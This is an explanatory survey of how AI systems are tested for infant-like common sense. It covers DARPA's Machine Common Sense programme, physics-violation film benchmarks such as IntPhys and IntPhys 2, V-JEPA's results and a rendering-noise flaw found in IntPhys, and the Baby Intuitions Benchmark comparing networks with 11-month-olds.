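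The team included films in which very little happens so that testers could separate a system's general bias from its reaction to events. A system that often labels these films implausible is probably not responding to a broken rule, and the testers can adjust its other scores accordingly.

### From watching to searching

Labelling films does not show that a system can use its knowledge. In 2022 the team was moving towards interactive tasks, in which the system travels around a simulated room to reach a reward. Next Century Corporation's *Scene File Schema*, part of the test software's documentation, allows the rooms to include pools of lava and holes too deep to escape.

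In the interactive version of the object permanence task, the system sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens on opposite sides of a room. The system can move only once the reward is hidden, so it has to treat it as still there, remember which side the reward is on and go to it.

Moore and colleagues wanted both versions of a task because young children can do well on one and badly on the other. When a barrier stops a falling object, two-year-olds still reach for the place where it would otherwise have landed. Yet much younger infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a barrier. The same gap appears between Piaget's search task and the drawbridge experiment. Clumsiness could not explain such a gap in a machine that moves easily. The gap might instead arise because recognising a violation takes less knowledge than predicting where an object will be.

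The use of rewards follows Animal-AI, a set of simulated tasks modelled on research into animal cognition. Animals, like infants, can't describe what they know, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Lucy Cheke, one of the creators of Animal-AI, gives the example of a cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel and can respond in several sensible ways.

Searching in the right place does not prove that a system has object permanence. Howard Shrobe, who later managed the programme, described a simple version of the test in Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids*. An object rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out. If the system goes behind the screen to find it, Shrobe said, "you can assume it has object permanence". But a system that always heads for the last place where it saw the object would also pass, even if it had no idea that the object still exists.

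*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses this problem with a set of object permanence tasks built in Animal-AI. Control tasks measure the other skills an agent needs, so that testers don't mistake poor steering for a failure to understand hidden objects. The researchers also tried their method on artificial agents whose abilities they already knew. "Achilles heel" agents have object permanence but are weak at something else. "Fraudster" agents lack object permanence but behave in sophisticated ways that look like it. A good method should detect object permanence in the Achilles heel agents but not in the fraudsters. Software makes this check easy, but it can't be done with babies because nobody knows in advance which of them have the ability.

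Roboticists still build tests of this kind. In one task from *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a simulated robot briefly sees a ball under one of two upside-down mugs hanging above a surface. The mugs then drop and hide the ball. The task is based on the stage at which Piaget's infants begin to search for hidden objects, so, as with his cloth task, a failure could come from clumsy movement instead of poor memory.

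### What the child-like half delivered

DARPA planned to run the programme for 48 months from June 2019, but Moore and colleagues expected it to end in 2024. The test software was still receiving updates in February 2024, according to CACI's *Machine Common Sense Documentation* (2024).

The programme's most visible results were in robotics. DARPA (2022) announced three of them, all from robots that had trained only in simulation:

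- At the University of California, Berkeley, a four-legged robot learned to adjust to changing ground. It could walk over slippery, leaf-covered steps without a camera, by sensing the position and movement of its own body.
- At Oregon State University, a two-legged robot called Cassie learned to carry shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. It walked on a treadmill for several minutes with each of four loads, whereas before this training it had fallen over immediately.
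- At the University of Utah, a robot hand learned to pick up objects it had never handled. It succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time in the real world, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods.

These are useful advances in physical skills, the side of Moravec's paradox where machines had been weakest. However, they are little evidence of progress on Gunning's 25 milestones, none of which is about keeping one's balance or gripping an object. The Berkeley robot got over the steps without seeing them, so it did not need the visual expectations about objects that infants show. The results also do not support the route claim, because nobody showed that these robots later learned language or planning faster than other systems.

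Other teams worked on intuitive psychology. Researchers from IBM, MIT and Harvard built a set of tests about how agents choose and pursue goals. They compared a neural network with a model that reasons backwards from an action to the plan behind it. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) concludes that to reach human scores, a system needs core knowledge of objects and some representation of how agents plan, which could be learned or built in. A New York University team used programme funding to compare infants with neural networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the networks did not capture what the infants knew.

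It is harder to say how close any system came to matching an 18-month-old. DARPA's targets are percentages of milestones on which a system performs as well as people do. Moore and colleagues deliberately reported which conditions made a task harder instead of giving an overall score, so their results can't be converted into such a percentage. The results do show that in 2022 the programme's systems still had trouble with screens and curved paths in a task based on abilities that infants have by 12 months.

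Moore later gave a talk that he called a post-mortem of the programme. In the abstract, in USC ISI's *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, he credits the programme with bringing psychologists and computer scientists together to design systems with some of the abilities of infants and toddlers. But he concentrates on the tests and on the "distinctive value" of psychology's experimental tools for evaluating AI, and adds that the programme highlighted weaknesses in current AI. Moore helped to write the tests, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but the published design supports his claim about psychology's tools. Factorial films and control conditions are useful to anyone testing a machine, whether or not machines have to develop as children do. The test scenes and software are also public, so other researchers can use them on newer systems.

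### How language models changed the programme's premise

The web-reading half of the programme was supposed to produce a better repository of common sense that other AI systems could consult. Gunning's leading example of a web-reading system in 2018 was NELL, which had been reading the Web around the clock since 2010. It had collected 120 million beliefs, such as that the Maple Leafs had won the Stanley Cup, each with a level of confidence. Gunning thought that systems like NELL could look up answers but rarely reason beyond them.

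DARPA reported that by June 2022 the web-reading teams at the University of Washington and the University of Southern California had moved on to building a machine-written knowledge base and training systems on video to forecast people's actions up to 30 seconds ahead. The Allen Institute, now called Ai2, describes a similar method in which a large general model writes out common sense knowledge and a smaller model learns from it. The large model thus replaces the Web as the source. If a model already has enough everyday knowledge to fill a repository, most developers can query the model directly, which makes the case for a separate repository much weaker.

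Language models also weakened one argument for the child-like half. Gunning expected machine common sense to depend on concepts grounded in perception and movement. He argued that people probably imagine the scene when asked whether an elephant fits through a doorway, and that even a saying about one door closing and another opening draws on memories of real doors. Yet models trained only on text later exceeded DARPA's final targets for several question sets, so answering such questions does not require perceptual experience, at least for a system trained on far more text than any person could read. This is evidence against a strong form of the prerequisite claim, though the questions cover only part of general intelligence and shortcuts account for some of the early scores.

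The text questions also became less useful as a final test as models' scores improved. *Context-rich evaluation of machine common sense* argues that researchers designed the existing tests for an earlier generation of models. It recommends asking follow-up questions and asking for explanations, much as an examiner does with a person.

Some people took the rise of language models as a reason to look to infants again. *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Human Centered, introduces an interview with Moore by describing language models as increasingly "intelligent" but without a baby's common sense, which it defines as the ability to generalise to new situations without words or extra training. The 2022 PIAGET results can't establish this version of the diagnostic claim, because they concern systems that the programme's teams built for the infant tasks. To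 test it, researchers have to give infant tasks to language models, or to multimodal models that can watch the films.

DARPA could have learned more about the route claim if it had given both halves of the programme the same tests. The child-like systems watched films and searched rooms, while the web-reading systems answered questions, and the plan did not call for testing either group on the other's tasks.

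## Videos of possible and impossible physical events

Researchers can test both multimodal models and world models on infant-style films. They can ask a multimodal model whether a film is possible, but a world model can't answer in words, so they measure its prediction errors instead. In 2025 a world model called V-JEPA, trained on ordinary videos, scored 98 per cent on one set of these films. Its developers at Meta concluded that a machine can learn basic physics without built-in knowledge of objects. In November 2026 another Meta team reported a flaw in those films that makes that score much less impressive.

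### From prediction error to score

A tester gives a world model the start of a video, and the model predicts the next part. Some models predict pixels, while others predict a representation, which is a list of numbers that a network uses to summarise what is in the picture. Researchers call the distance between the prediction and what the video then shows "surprise". They usually measure it as the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and they repeat the measurement throughout the video.

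An error means little on its own, so the tester compares a matched pair of films, only one of which shows something impossible. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the usual score for a pair as

*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

where *E* is the average prediction error over a film. The model gets the pair right if *S* is above zero. Guessing gets half the pairs right.

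This table gives invented numbers for two matched pairs of films, each divided into four stretches. In both impossible films, a ball vanishes in the third stretch.

| Film (invented numbers) | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, possible | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Empty room, impossible | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Windy garden, possible | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
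| Windy garden, impossible | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The model gets both pairs right, since *S* is 0.04 in the room and 0.03 in the garden. This is relative scoring, which compares each film only with its partner. Absolute scoring uses one threshold for all films, like the cut-off in the PIAGET tests. Here the best threshold gets only three of the four films right, because the possible garden film has a higher average (0.31) than the impossible room film (0.15).

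Absolute scoring is harder because some films are difficult to predict even when nothing impossible happens. Moving leaves, for example, are hard to predict whether or not a ball vanishes. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) explain in *IntPhys 2* that the measure of surprise must depend as little as possible on this general difficulty. Absolute scoring is also closer to how people take these tests, since they judge one film at a time, so comparing a machine's relative score with a human score makes the machine look better than it should.

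Averaging can also hide a brief event. The vanishing ball adds 0.16 to the error in one stretch of the room film but only 0.04 to the film's average error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that the largest error works better than the average when a model judges each film on its own. Using the largest error would still fail in the invented example, because the garden film's largest error without an impossible event (0.32) exceeds the room film's largest error with one (0.27).

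### IntPhys, PLATO and InfLevel

Ronan Riochet, Emmanuel Dupoux and colleagues released IntPhys in 2018. It tests whether a model has learned that objects persist when hidden, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Its computer-generated training videos show only possible events.

Each IntPhys test scene consists of four films. For object permanence, one possible film has a single object behind a screen and the other has two. Riochet and colleagues joined the start of each possible film to the end of the other to make two impossible films, in which one object becomes two or two become one. Every start and every end therefore occurs in both a possible and an impossible film, so it should not be possible to tell from a single frame which kind of film it is. Online workers provided the human baseline and made more mistakes when the event happened behind a screen. Early networks that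 predicted pixels did much worse than people.

DeepMind's PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, is a network designed to represent a scene as separate objects. Its first part receives each frame with masks that mark which pixels belong to which object, and it turns each object into a separate code. Its second part predicts how the codes will change. Piloto and colleagues trained PLATO on computer-generated films of possible events. Training on 28 hours of film was enough for it to score above chance on all five principles, including solidity and continuity, in their own test, Physical Concepts. Similar networks without separate object codes did much worse. This suggests that dividing a scene into objects helps a network learn physics, but PLATO did not have to identify the objects itself because the masks supplied them.

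The Allen Institute for AI built InfLevel, also from 2022, with developmental psychologists from the University of Illinois, including Renée Baillargeon, who had run the drawbridge experiment. *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, by Weihs and Kembhavi, describes its films, which show real people handling real objects and test continuity, solidity and gravity. In one, a person shows that a cup has no bottom and then drops a ball into it. If the ball stays in the cup, the film shows an impossible event. To recognize this, the viewer has to remember that the cup has no bottom, because the ball would stay in an ordinary cup.

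InfLevel came with no training videos. The institute tested existing video models by measuring how much each test video differed from their training data, and used studies of infants aged about four and a half months as its human standard. No model could reliably distinguish videos of possible events from videos of impossible ones. For some models, a video of a dropped pen floating differed less from the training data than one of the pen falling.

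### V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos

V-JEPA has no object masks. During training, the software hides part of a video. An encoder network turns the rest into a representation, and a predictor network uses it to predict the representation of the hidden part. Because the model predicts a representation instead of pixels, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of a leaf.

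Garrido and colleagues tested versions of V-JEPA trained on about two million videos of people cooking, playing sport and handling things. None of the training videos came from the tests. The best version got 98 per cent of pairs right on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP (another set of simulated films) and 62 per cent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly above untrained networks. On IntPhys's private test films, V-JEPA equalled or beat the online workers on every property.

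The result held up when Garrido and colleagues changed the model's size, the amount of training video and the masking method. A small version with 115 million parameters still scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys, and one trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored over 70 per cent on every property. Hiding random parts of each video instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about five points. The type of video mattered more. Models trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance, while those trained on tutorial videos did best.

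V-JEPA was much better at some principles than others. A version trained only on tutorials scored 72 per cent on InfLevel's object permanence films, compared with about 53 for untrained networks. It did not significantly beat untrained networks on InfLevel's gravity films, GRASP's collision films, or either benchmark's films about solidity, the principle that the drawbridge experiment tested in five-month-olds.

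Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos and that the model's memory is too short. The model processes three or four seconds at a time, so it may no longer have the view of the missing bottom of InfLevel's cup when the ball drops in. For every model and property, they also chose the length of preceding video that gave the best score, so the comparison between models is fair but the scores are somewhat optimistic.

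### IntPhys 2 and current multimodal models

Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2 in June 2025 because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the original. They made 1,416 films in a game engine, with realistic light and shadow, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. One set of four shows a silver ball rolling down a path, sometimes with a brick in the way. The ball should change course if it hits a brick and otherwise roll straight on, so the same straight motion is possible in one film and impossible in another.

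The films are for testing only, so each model relies on what it learned elsewhere. For the human baseline, people first watched ten possible films and then rated others from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each film, and Bordes and colleagues took the majority verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Meta has not released the answers for the films in the held-out set.

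| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (predicts pixels) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from almost perfect to near chance. Bordes and colleagues attribute this partly to objects staying hidden longer. World models did slightly better than chance when they could compare the videos in a pair, and moved closer to chance when they had to judge each video on its own.

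The multimodal models' answers were also unstable. Bordes and colleagues rendered some scenes three times, with differences people would hardly notice, and the models sometimes changed their answers. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Giving a model more frames usually lowered its score, although more frames should make a brief event easier to see.

Multimodal models have closed about half the gap to people on IntPhys 2 since the 2025 tests. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) quotes scores of 77.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from a dashboard kept by the Center for AI Safety. Both models judged each film on its own, which is harder than comparing pairs. The newer versions of V-JEPA tested in the paper were still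 no better than guessing, even on pairs. In early 2025, V-JEPA's success and the multimodal models' failure suggested that a machine learns physics by predicting video and not by learning mainly from text, but multimodal models now do better than V-JEPA on IntPhys 2.

A system can also score highly on pairs from IntPhys 2 by using a cue simpler than physics. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used four networks trained only on still images. Each network summarises every frame as a list of numbers, so a video becomes a path through the space of possible summaries. The method measured how jerky each path was, for example how sharply it turned or how much its speed varied, and picked the video with the jerkier path as the impossible one. It got 93.3 per cent of pairs right when it used the answer from the most confident of the four networks.

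Internò and colleagues call the link between jerky paths and impossible events purely statistical and don't claim that the networks represent physics. Their method compares the two films in a pair, so it doesn't explain how GPT-6 Astra can judge a single film. But it means a future world model could do very well on the pairs without having learned that hidden objects persist.

### The flaw in the original films

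Riochet and colleagues made the impossible videos in IntPhys by joining pieces of possible ones. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that the possible videos differ in rendering noise by one or two grey levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join. When the event happens behind a screen, the join comes seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything impossible.

To measure how much the noise reveals, they wrote a simple detector that finds the first frame where the two films of a pair differ and picks the film whose background changes more at that point. The detector has no information about objects or motion, but it got 99.8 per cent of the 6,480 pairs right. In the remaining 12 pairs, the two films were identical or differed only in their last four frames.

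Villar-Corrales and colleagues then repaired the films by copying pixels from the possible film into the impossible one wherever corresponding pixels were within three grey levels of each other. The noise no longer changes at the join, and the two films differ only in the physical event. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right. AVJ-WM is their own world model.

| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
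|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3 | 58.4 | 52.6 |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3 | 64.7 | 51.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| Noise detector | 99.8 | not tested | not tested |

Four of the five world models lost between 12 and 29 points. Their scores also ended up much closer together, which suggests that sensitivity to the noise explained most of the differences between them. The scores were still well above chance, since guessing on this many pairs would almost always score within about one point of 50 per cent. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 scored 83 per cent on continuity and 72 on permanence but only 53 on shape.

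Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not retest the V-JEPA model that scored 98 per cent, so its score on the repaired films is unknown. Closely related models did so much worse on them that the 98 per cent is no longer good evidence of near-perfect intuitive physics. The comparison with people is also unreliable. People can't see a change of one or two grey levels, so the online workers had to judge the event itself.

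Garrido and colleagues had checked for shortcuts of this kind by running untrained networks on the same films, and those networks scored about 51 per cent. This check would have revealed a difference that any network picks up, but a network may become sensitive to faint noise only through training. Dupoux co-wrote the original IntPhys paper, the V-JEPA study and the 2026 paper that reported the flaw.

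The V-JEPA result still holds in a weaker form. InfLevel's films are recordings of real objects, so they don't contain this rendering noise. V-JEPA 2.1 got 81 per cent of pairs right on the continuity films, but every world model that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested was at chance on the solidity and gravity films. Together with the repaired IntPhys scores, this suggests that world models learn from ordinary video that objects usually continue to exist and move continuously, but not that one solid object blocks another.

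### Measuring surprise where the violation is visible

A model can get a pair right because of an error in an irrelevant part of the video. Xu and Cai therefore marked the frames and image regions where each violation is visible, and calculated *S* only there. They compared this local score with the usual score, which averages over the whole image.

The two scores can disagree in either direction. For one pair, the local score was clearly positive (0.069) but the whole-picture score was negative (−0.017), so averaging hid a correct response. For another, the whole-picture score was just above zero (0.0007) but the local score was negative (−0.032), so the model got that pair right only because of errors away from the event.

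Xu and Cai report that the two scores disagreed on 28.7 per cent of 150 pairs from PLATO's test, Physical Concepts. This was early in the training of a small V-JEPA model, which got 71 pairs right on the local score and 66 on the other. Guessing would get about 75 right, so the disagreement is mostly due to guessing. By the end of training, the scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs.

A V-JEPA model trained on videos from infants' head cameras got about 80 per cent of the continuity pairs right on the whole-picture score but only 54 per cent on the local score, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. One of the large V-JEPA models trained on two million videos got about 68 per cent on the whole-picture score and about 73 per cent on the local score, which supports the claim that it responds to the event itself, though only for continuity. All four models that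 Xu and Cai compared scored below 50 per cent on directional inertia, the principle that a moving object keeps its direction unless something acts on it.

Local scores can also fail when an object vanishes, because the empty background it leaves may be easier to predict than a moving object. The possible film can then have the larger error at the place where the object vanishes in the impossible film. Xu and Cai suggest that this explains some negative scores on IntPhys, but they have not tested it.

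### Physics inside the network

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for information about physics inside video models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from the activity of one layer of a network. If a probe is accurate, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes could not distinguish possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose abruptly from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the end. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAEv2 model, which predicts pixels, although V-JEPA's developers had found that VideoMAEv2's prediction errors separated possible from impossible videos hardly better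 than chance. A model can therefore contain information that its surprise score does not reflect.

Joseph and colleagues published in February 2026, before the discovery of the noise in IntPhys. They trained the probes on labelled IntPhys films, so the probes may have learned to detect the noise as well as the physics. The finding about depth is safer than the accuracy figures because it doesn't depend on IntPhys alone. In separate films of a rolling ball, the direction of motion also became detectable about a third of the way through the network. The difference between an ordinary video and one with its frames shuffled became detectable at about the same depth.

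V-JEPA 2 apparently doesn't work like a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores each object's position and velocity and reuses them for every calculation. The network's information about direction overlapped very little with the information that separated possible from impossible videos. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions of the network's activity. Changing the activity along only one of them left the direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing it along all of them brought the direction within half a degree.

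Both abilities did depend on some of the same parts of the model. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the connections between neighbouring moments in layers about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, accuracy on the IntPhys films fell from 78 to 52 per cent, while recognition of still images fell only from 34 to 30 per cent. This is evidence that the model uses motion over time and doesn't only classify individual frames, though tracking when the noise changes would also require comparing frames.

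### Predicting which way a scene will go

Violation-of-expectation tests measure whether a model recognises an impossible event. Models that generate videos can be given the harder task of showing what will happen next. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video generators by giving them a single starting picture. It used 300 matched pairs in which a small change to the picture reverses the outcome. For example, a box resting near the edge of a table will fall if it is placed slightly further out.

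A generator succeeded on a pair of pictures only if it showed the right outcome for both. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and always showing the same outcome would never succeed. The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3 per cent. It scored 31.3 per cent on realistic pictures, but no generator scored more than 5.3 per cent on simulated ones. The generators showed the same outcome for both pictures in 72 per cent of realistic pairs and 89 per cent of simulated ones, so scores below chance don't mean that they got the physics backwards.

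Luo and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. They moved objects in small steps across the tipping point, and the generators' outcomes barely changed, so the generators were not just putting the tipping point in the wrong place. Gemini 4 Argon got 87.3 per cent of the realistic pairs right when it answered in words, and 93.3 per cent when it also wrote code to measure distances in the picture, so the pictures did not lack the necessary detail.

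Telling the generators the correct outcome in advance raised the best score to 73.7 per cent. The generators can therefore often draw the right outcome but can't work out from the picture which outcome is right. Two Gemini models judged the videos in the main test, and one of them also judged the videos that the generators made after learning the outcome. Unclear videos counted as failures. They made up about 14 per cent of the videos in the simulated tests, so they can't account for most of the failures.

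The Flip Test does not include V-JEPA, which can't produce a video to judge. The test's results fit the view of V-JEPA's developers that predicting pixels is a poor way to learn physics. They fit less well with the idea that multimodal models lack physical knowledge because they learn mainly from text, since those models did far better than the video generators on the same pictures. The test also demands more precision than infant studies do. A five-month-old can expect a box to block a screen without being able to judge the box's position to within a few millimetres.

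### Pairs that need sound as well as sight

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also built IntPhys-X, which a model can't solve from the picture or the sound alone. A model might hear three drum strikes and have to choose between a silent video showing two strikes and one showing three. In other items, it must match a sound to an object's size, material or location.

In the hardest task, three cups, the model first learns which sounds accompany which movements of the cups. It then hears only the sounds and must work out where the hidden ball ends up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the simulated films, where guessing would score 50%. JEP-AV learns by predicting representations, as V-JEPA does, but from sound as well as video.

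| Task | People | JEP-AV, large | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 98.7 | 74.2 | 55.8 |
| Timing | 95.0 | 83.7 | 55.2 |
| Size | 89.9 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Material | 96.6 | 45.5 | 58.5 |
| Location | 94.5 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Three cups | 84.4 | not tested | 50.8 |

JEP-AV did much better than Gemini on number and timing. The multimodal models in the test receive only a few frames per second, which explains part of the difference. When people watched at two frames per second, their timing score fell from 95 to 72 per cent. But a low frame rate can't explain why JEP-AV was at chance on size, material and location.

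Gemini 4 Argon scored 79 per cent on material in real recordings but 58.5 per cent in the simulated films, which differ from one another only in material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suggest that multimodal models rely on learned associations between familiar objects and their usual sounds instead of inferring the material from the video and audio. If so, this is the same kind of shortcut as using word associations to answer text benchmarks, and testing on real recordings alone would not have exposed it.

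The 2025 claim about V-JEPA was based on silent films, so these results neither confirm nor refute it. They do suggest that training a model to predict representations teaches it the timing of events better than the materials of objects. The team's world model, AVJ-WM, also generalised poorly to new scenes, scoring 88 per cent on timing in real recordings but 44 per cent in simulated ones.

### Must object knowledge be built in?

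Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning principle, without hardwired core knowledge. Their strongest evidence was V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on IntPhys. Once the results from the repaired films and InfLevel are included, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a network without built-in objects can learn something about persistence and continuity. This still counts against the view that no machine could learn these principles without a special system for objects. Results from PLATO had suggested that separate object codes were essential, but V-JEPA has none. Joseph and colleagues found that its information about motion was spread across the picture rather than attached to particular objects.

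V-JEPA has not learned all of Kinzler and Spelke's principles about objects, and it was weakest where objects block or push one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a future version may need a longer memory, more layers of prediction or the ability to act on objects itself. A proponent of core knowledge could answer that V-JEPA lacks a system for objects. Existing tests can't show which explanation is right.

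Evidence that a machine learned an ability also does not show how infants acquire it. Core knowledge is a theory about what humans have from birth, whereas V-JEPA was trained extensively. Even the version trained on only 128 hours of unique video processed that footage repeatedly, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video.

Researchers have tried to make the comparison fairer by training V-JEPA on what infants see. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, Legris and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from head cameras worn by three young children. Xu and Cai report that the resulting model did poorly on IntPhys 2. This is weak evidence that infants' visual experience is insufficient, because V-JEPA models trained on millions of videos also do poorly on that test. Xu and Cai trained another model on head-camera recordings from more children, taken from a collection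 of about 868 hours. Its final scores were near 50 per cent on Physical Concepts and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

Both head-camera models had much less training than the large ones. By Xu and Cai's figures, the large V-JEPA model processed about 100 times as many clips as their own model and nearly 600 times as many as the model of Su and colleagues. It was also a bigger network. The head-camera models could therefore have failed because of the kind of video, the amount of training or the size of the network. To find out whether built-in objects help, researchers would have to train one network with object codes and one without on the same videos for the same time, then compare them on the repaired IntPhys films and on films that test solidity.

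## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark: infants and networks watch the same films

The question of what a machine needs built in also arises for intuitive psychology, where researchers have compared networks with infants directly. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned well-known infant experiments about goals and preferences into thousands of short animated films. The group later showed some of these to 11-month-olds.

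The films imitate an animation that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published in 1944. In that animation, two triangles and a circle move about, and most people see the large triangle chasing the other two shapes. In BIB, the viewer looks down on a grid world where simple coloured shapes represent agents, objects and tools. The agents have no eyes or limbs, so a viewer can recognise them only by how they move. Plain shapes let a program generate as many films as a network needs for training. They also make a network less likely to fail because it can't identify the shapes.

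### One task from start to finish

Each test begins with eight familiarisation films, which show how a particular agent behaves. A ninth film then has either an expected or an unexpected ending.

The preference task follows a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants aged five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the leftward movement was familiar. They seemed to expect the hand to reach for the same toy rather than to the same side.

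In BIB's version, an agent starts from the same spot in all eight films and goes to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The ninth film uses the object positions from one of the earlier films but swaps the two objects. For an agent that has been going to object A on the left, the table shows what each ending has in common with the earlier films.

| Film | Object reached | Place reached | Path |
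|---|---|---|---|
| Eight familiarisation films | A | Left | Leftward |
| Expected ending | A (familiar) | Right (new) | Rightward (new) |
| Unexpected ending | B (new) | Left (familiar) | Leftward (familiar) |

Gandhi and colleagues deliberately made the expected ending look less familiar than the unexpected one. A viewer who notices only movement should therefore react more strongly to the expected ending. To react more strongly to the unexpected ending, the viewer must have tracked which object the agent goes to. The drawbridge experiment used the same design.

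As with the physics films, the testers compare a network's largest prediction error on each of the two endings. A network that has learned "this agent goes left" will score well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One of the first networks tested on BIB scored 26.3 per cent, which is more informative about its mistake than a score near 50 would have been.

The swap does not rule out every simple explanation. The agent never touches object B in the familiarisation films, so a viewer who merely associates the agent with object A might also react to the unexpected ending, without thinking that the agent wants A.

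### Individuals, obstacles, detours and tools

The second task tests whether a viewer ties a preference to the individual who has it. In a 2007 study by Jennifer Buresh and Woodward, infants of 9 and 13 months looked longer when an actor reached for a toy that the same actor had previously passed over, but they had no such expectation about a different actor. In BIB, an agent chooses the same object eight times, and then either that agent or a newcomer goes to the other object. The viewer should be surprised only if the original agent switches.

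The third task concerns blocked goals. Scott and Baillargeon reported in 2013 that 16-month-olds expected a person facing two identical objects to reach for the one in an open container, not the one under a lid. In both of BIB's endings, the agent goes to the object it likes less. This is reasonable when walls surround its favourite, and unexpected when it could have reached either object.

BIB's efficient-action task follows a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle, and were surprised when it made the same jump after the obstacle had gone. In BIB, an agent goes round a wall eight times. The wall then disappears or moves, and the agent takes either an efficient path or an inefficient one. In some pairs the two paths take the same time, so a viewer can't succeed by reacting to how long the journey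 takes. In another version, an agent takes detours from the start with no wall in its way. A viewer should be less surprised when this agent takes another detour than when a previously efficient agent takes one.

The last task involves a tool. Jessica Sommerville and Woodward found in 2005 that 12-month-olds understood pulling a cloth as a way to get the toy lying on it. In BIB, a green barrier keeps the agent from an object, so the agent fetches a key, puts it in a lock, waits for the barrier to vanish and goes to the object. In the test films, the barrier is absent, present but out of the way, or still blocking the object. Fetching the key makes sense only in the last case.

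Networks train on 28,000 background episodes, all with expected endings. These episodes present the parts of each task separately. One set shows agents choosing consistently between two objects right beside them, and another shows an agent travelling to a single object. A network has to combine both to predict that an agent will travel to its preferred object. In the training films with keys, the barrier surrounds the agent, but in the test it surrounds the object.

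### What the 11-month-olds expected

Stojnić and colleagues tested infants over Zoom. Parents kept their eyes closed, and an experimenter who could not see which film was playing recorded how long the infant looked at the screen. Each film froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed up for a minute or until the infant looked away for two seconds.

In the first experiment, 26 infants saw only the preference task and the basic efficiency task, and they looked longer at the unexpected ending in both. The second experiment used all six tasks with 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six. The researchers had preregistered it, which means they publicly fixed the design and analysis in advance. The table gives the results of the second experiment. The last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no preference for either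 ending.

| Task | Infants' looking | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | Longer at the unexpected ending | 0.049 |
| Preference of an individual | No clear difference, leaning towards the expected ending | 0.071 |
| Blocked goal | No difference | 0.891 |
| Efficient agent | Longer at the unexpected ending | 0.008 |
| Inefficient agent | No clear difference | 0.119 |
| Tool | No difference | 0.853 |

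The efficiency result is the more convincing of the two successes. The preference result only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the infants did not look longer at unexpected endings across the six tasks as a whole. It is more credible because the first experiment found the same thing.

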